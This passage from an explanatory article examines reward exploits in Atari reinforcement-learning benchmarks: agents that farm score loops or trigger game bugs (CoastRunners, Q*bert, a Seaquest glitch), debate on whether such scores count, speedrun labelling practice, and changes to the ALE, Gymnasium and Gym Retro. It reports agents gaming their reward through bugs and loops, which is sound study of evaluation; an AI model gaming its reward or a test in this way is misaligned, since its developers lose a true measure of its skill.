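The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The researchers chose variations where most agents did worse and where they expected people to do at least as well, so the results don't show how often shortcuts occur in Atari games generally. People also played the simplified version last, after half an hour of practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents' networks stayed fixed.

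The experiments are better evidence that an agent relies on a particular cue. If an agent fails when only the opponent's behaviour changes, it must have depended on that behaviour. But the researchers had to suspect the cue, or find it in a decision tree, before they could design the test.

### Should an exploit's score count?

One argument for counting exploit scores is that the researchers asked for points and the agent got them. Amodei called the CoastRunners loop the correct solution for this reason. Machado and colleagues warn about score loops but still use the score as their main measure because other researchers do.

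There is also a practical case for accepting such scores. The scoring rule is fixed before the experiment, while a ban on exploits requires someone to decide afterwards which points were fair. That decision can be hard even without a bug, as with the Gopher agent that guarded its last carrot. Researchers who compare their own agent with a rival's also have a stake in the decision.

The argument for rejecting exploit scores is that researchers use the benchmark as evidence of skill. They cite a high Atari score to show that a method can learn to play many games, and exploiting a bug in one game doesn't show that. A single bug can also distort a comparison, as one did with the Q\*bert agent's average.

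A ban would be hard to enforce because nobody has checked most published scores for exploits. It would take points from teams that examined their agents and reported bugs, but not from teams that never looked. QR-DQN-1's unexplained score of 572,510 in Q\*bert would probably still have counted.

A third option is to report exploit scores separately, as people who make tool-assisted speedruns already do. They use an emulator to record button presses frame by frame, going back to fix mistakes, and try to reach a goal as fast as possible. The finished recording shows what the game allows rather than how quickly a person can react.

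eien86 submitted one for Pinball on the Nintendo Entertainment System to TASVideos, a website that judges and publishes these recordings. The goal was to reach 100,000 points as soon as possible. A search program called JaffarPlus, which examined about four million game states per second, found a way to make the console run part of its working memory as if it were program code. One of the resulting instructions added 1 to the digit that counts hundreds of thousands.

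The judge accepted the recording under the label "100000 points, glitched", which distinguished it from ordinary play. The site would also accept a recording that reached 100,000 points without glitches and one that reached the maximum score, so players could still compete without using the glitch.

*Submission #4291* (morningpee, 2014) reaches 999,999 points in the Atari game Seaquest. Normally, when the player's submarine hits a fish, the fish disappears at once and the submarine disappears 35 frames later. If they touch in a particular way, the fish stays and prevents the submarine's countdown from finishing. The game then keeps awarding points for the collision.

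The recording sets this up with only six seconds of button presses. The score then climbs on its own to the maximum, which it reaches after 22 minutes and 53 seconds. morningpee gives the rate as 20 points per frame, but at that rate the score would reach the maximum in about 14 minutes, so the true average must be nearer 12. The speedrunner later withdrew the submission to remake it with a different goal.

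If the glitch also works in the ALE, an agent that found it would score more than 200,000 points under a five-minute cap and the maximum score under a 30-minute cap. Sticky actions could disrupt the approach to the fish, but not the long collision, because the player presses no buttons during the collision.

Separate reporting is the best of the three options for research because it keeps both results. In Q\*bert, the researchers could have reported eight games of almost a million points, 22 games of a few thousand, and the bug that caused the difference. Readers could then use the first figure to study search and the second to study ordinary play. But researchers should correct false points from a misread score, because the game never awarded them.

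Speedrunners also make their results easy to check. The Pinball submission identifies the exact ROM, and other people can replay the recorded button presses. Researchers could do the same with games in Gym Retro, OpenAI's 2018 platform for console games. According to OpenAI's *Python API*, Gym Retro can save the starting state and every button press in a file about a thousandth the size of a video. Because the emulators are deterministic, replaying the file gives the same result every time.

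### Changes to the Atari benchmark

OpenAI's Gym originally used its own copy of the ALE, which fell behind the official version. *The Arcade Learning Environment: Version 0.7* announced in 2021 that the official software would replace this copy. In 2024, the ALE moved to Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* describes the later decision to run the ALE and Gymnasium as separate projects.

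Each game has several names, such as Breakout-v0 or Breakout-v4, and the ending of the name determines the test conditions. The settings in the table come from the Farama Foundation's current documentation and an older Gym page.

| Version | Chance of repeating the last action | Frames per decision | Actions offered by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 25% | 2 to 4, at random | Only those useful in the game |
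| v4 | 0% | 2 to 4, at random | Only those useful in the game |
| NoFrameskip-v4 | 0% | 1 | Only those useful in the game |
| v5, originally | 25% | 5 | All 18 |
| v5, since February 2022 | 25% | 4 | Only those useful in the game |

The maintainers changed v5 after a few months to match what most researchers had done since DQN. They kept the name, so two "v5" scores may come from different conditions. In doing so, they also dropped the full set of 18 actions that Machado's team had recommended.

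In 2025, the maintainers cut the number of registered names from 960 to 210. They kept v5 because it follows the recommended practice, and NoFrameskip-v4 because it was the most popular. Keeping NoFrameskip-v4 makes new results comparable with old ones, but it has no sticky actions, so an agent can still replay a memorised sequence unless researchers add randomness themselves.

Sticky actions have been on by default in the ALE itself since 2015, though v4 turns them off. Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* says that 25% was the highest setting at which human testers noticed no delay. The ALE also separates its reset command from the console's reset switch, so an agent can't restart a game by pressing buttons.

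The next table lists changes that affect scores or how episodes end. The first two come from the Farama Foundation's *ChangeLog* for early versions, and most of the rest come from its release notes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2012 | Corrected the episode cap for some agents |
| April 2014 | Corrected total rewards misreported under frame skipping |
| June 2015 | Added sticky actions |
| December 2017 | Added game modes and difficulty levels; corrected when Q\*bert ends and which actions Pong offers |
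| September 2021 | Removed hidden randomness; corrected a controller fault in Surround |
| September 2022 | Separated reaching the cap from losing the game |
| February 2025 | Corrected a fault that set paddle strength to zero for some users |

The Q\*bert correction concerned how the ALE detects the end of the game. It is unrelated to the blinking pyramid bug, which keeps a level from ending and which Chrabaszcz and colleagues described two months after the correction came out.

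Before the 2021 correction, the ALE was less deterministic than researchers had believed. Some games generate random-looking numbers from the console's state, and the ALE didn't fully control that state at the start. The maintainers observed this in about 20% of supported games, to varying degrees. Removing this randomness made experiments easier to repeat, but also made memorised sequences more reliable when sticky actions are off.

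Since 2022, the ALE has reported whether a game ended in a loss or was cut off by the time cap, which affects what an agent should learn from the last step. After a loss, the learning target is only the last reward, but if the cap interrupts the game, the target should also include later points. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 earns 10 points on the last step before the cap, and the next screen is worth 500. The correct target is 10 + 0.99 × 500 = 505, but software that treats the cap as a loss would use 10. The agent would then learn to undervalue positions where it was doing well.

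The same release added optional settings for clipping rewards and for ending an episode when the agent loses a life. Researchers had often written this code themselves, so two teams' versions of the same method could differ slightly. The options help only if researchers report which ones they used.

### How Gym Retro limits the buttons

An agent in OpenAI's Gym Retro controls each button separately, so it could press combinations that a person can't. An Atari game in Gym Retro has eight buttons, which gives 2^8 = 256 combinations, while the ALE offers 18 actions. By default, Gym Retro filters out combinations that are "invalid or not allowed".

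The documentation doesn't list the blocked combinations, but left and right together is probably one of them, since a joystick can't point both ways. Programmers writing for a real controller had little reason to handle that input, so allowing it could expose bugs that no ordinary player could reach. Researchers can turn the filter off, and must do so to replay recordings that contain unusual combinations.

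The Farama Foundation now maintains a successor called Stable Retro, where agents can't press Start by default. Start pauses many console games, so an agent that loses points for dying could otherwise avoid the loss by pausing forever. Some games need Start to continue after a death, so whoever adds such a game has to enable the button.

The Farama Foundation's guide for people adding games also warns about score loops. If a player can stand in one place and keep scoring by attacking an enemy that reappears, the guide recommends a different reward. It describes how to avoid false points too. For example, software that reads too many bytes as the score may work normally until a later level stores something else in the extra bytes, and then report an enormous score.

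The maintainers have been more willing to change rewards here than in the ALE. According to Safety CLI's *stable retro*, a copy of the project's list of changes, they moved some buggy games out of the stable collection and changed the rewards in others, mostly to correct bugs. OpenAI's original Gym Retro repository has been read-only since 29 May 2026, so further corrections will have to come from the successor.

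### Faults that remain

The ALE's release notes up to May 2026 list no fix for score rollover, although Go-Explore's developers had written one for Montezuma's Revenge. The notes also don't list the fault that stops a player from reaching the next level on the last life, or the hangs in BattleZone and Yars' Revenge. A few early entries read only "some game fixes", so these faults may have been fixed without being named, but researchers can't rely on that.

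The notes also list no upgrade to a newer version of the Stella emulator. Instead, the maintainers have corrected and removed individual parts of the old one. An upgrade might fix the hangs, but it could also change the timing of every game and make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

The documentation now lists eight games that stand still until the agent presses a button, and explains which button to press. The maintainers have not changed the games themselves.

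No maintainer has removed the bugs in the original Atari programs or changed the scoring rules that reward loops. Adding warnings would be less disruptive than changing the games. For example, the software could use a test like Mhammedi and Cohan's to flag the treasure room curse and leave the score unchanged. The release notes list no such feature, so each research team still has to recognise known exploits itself.
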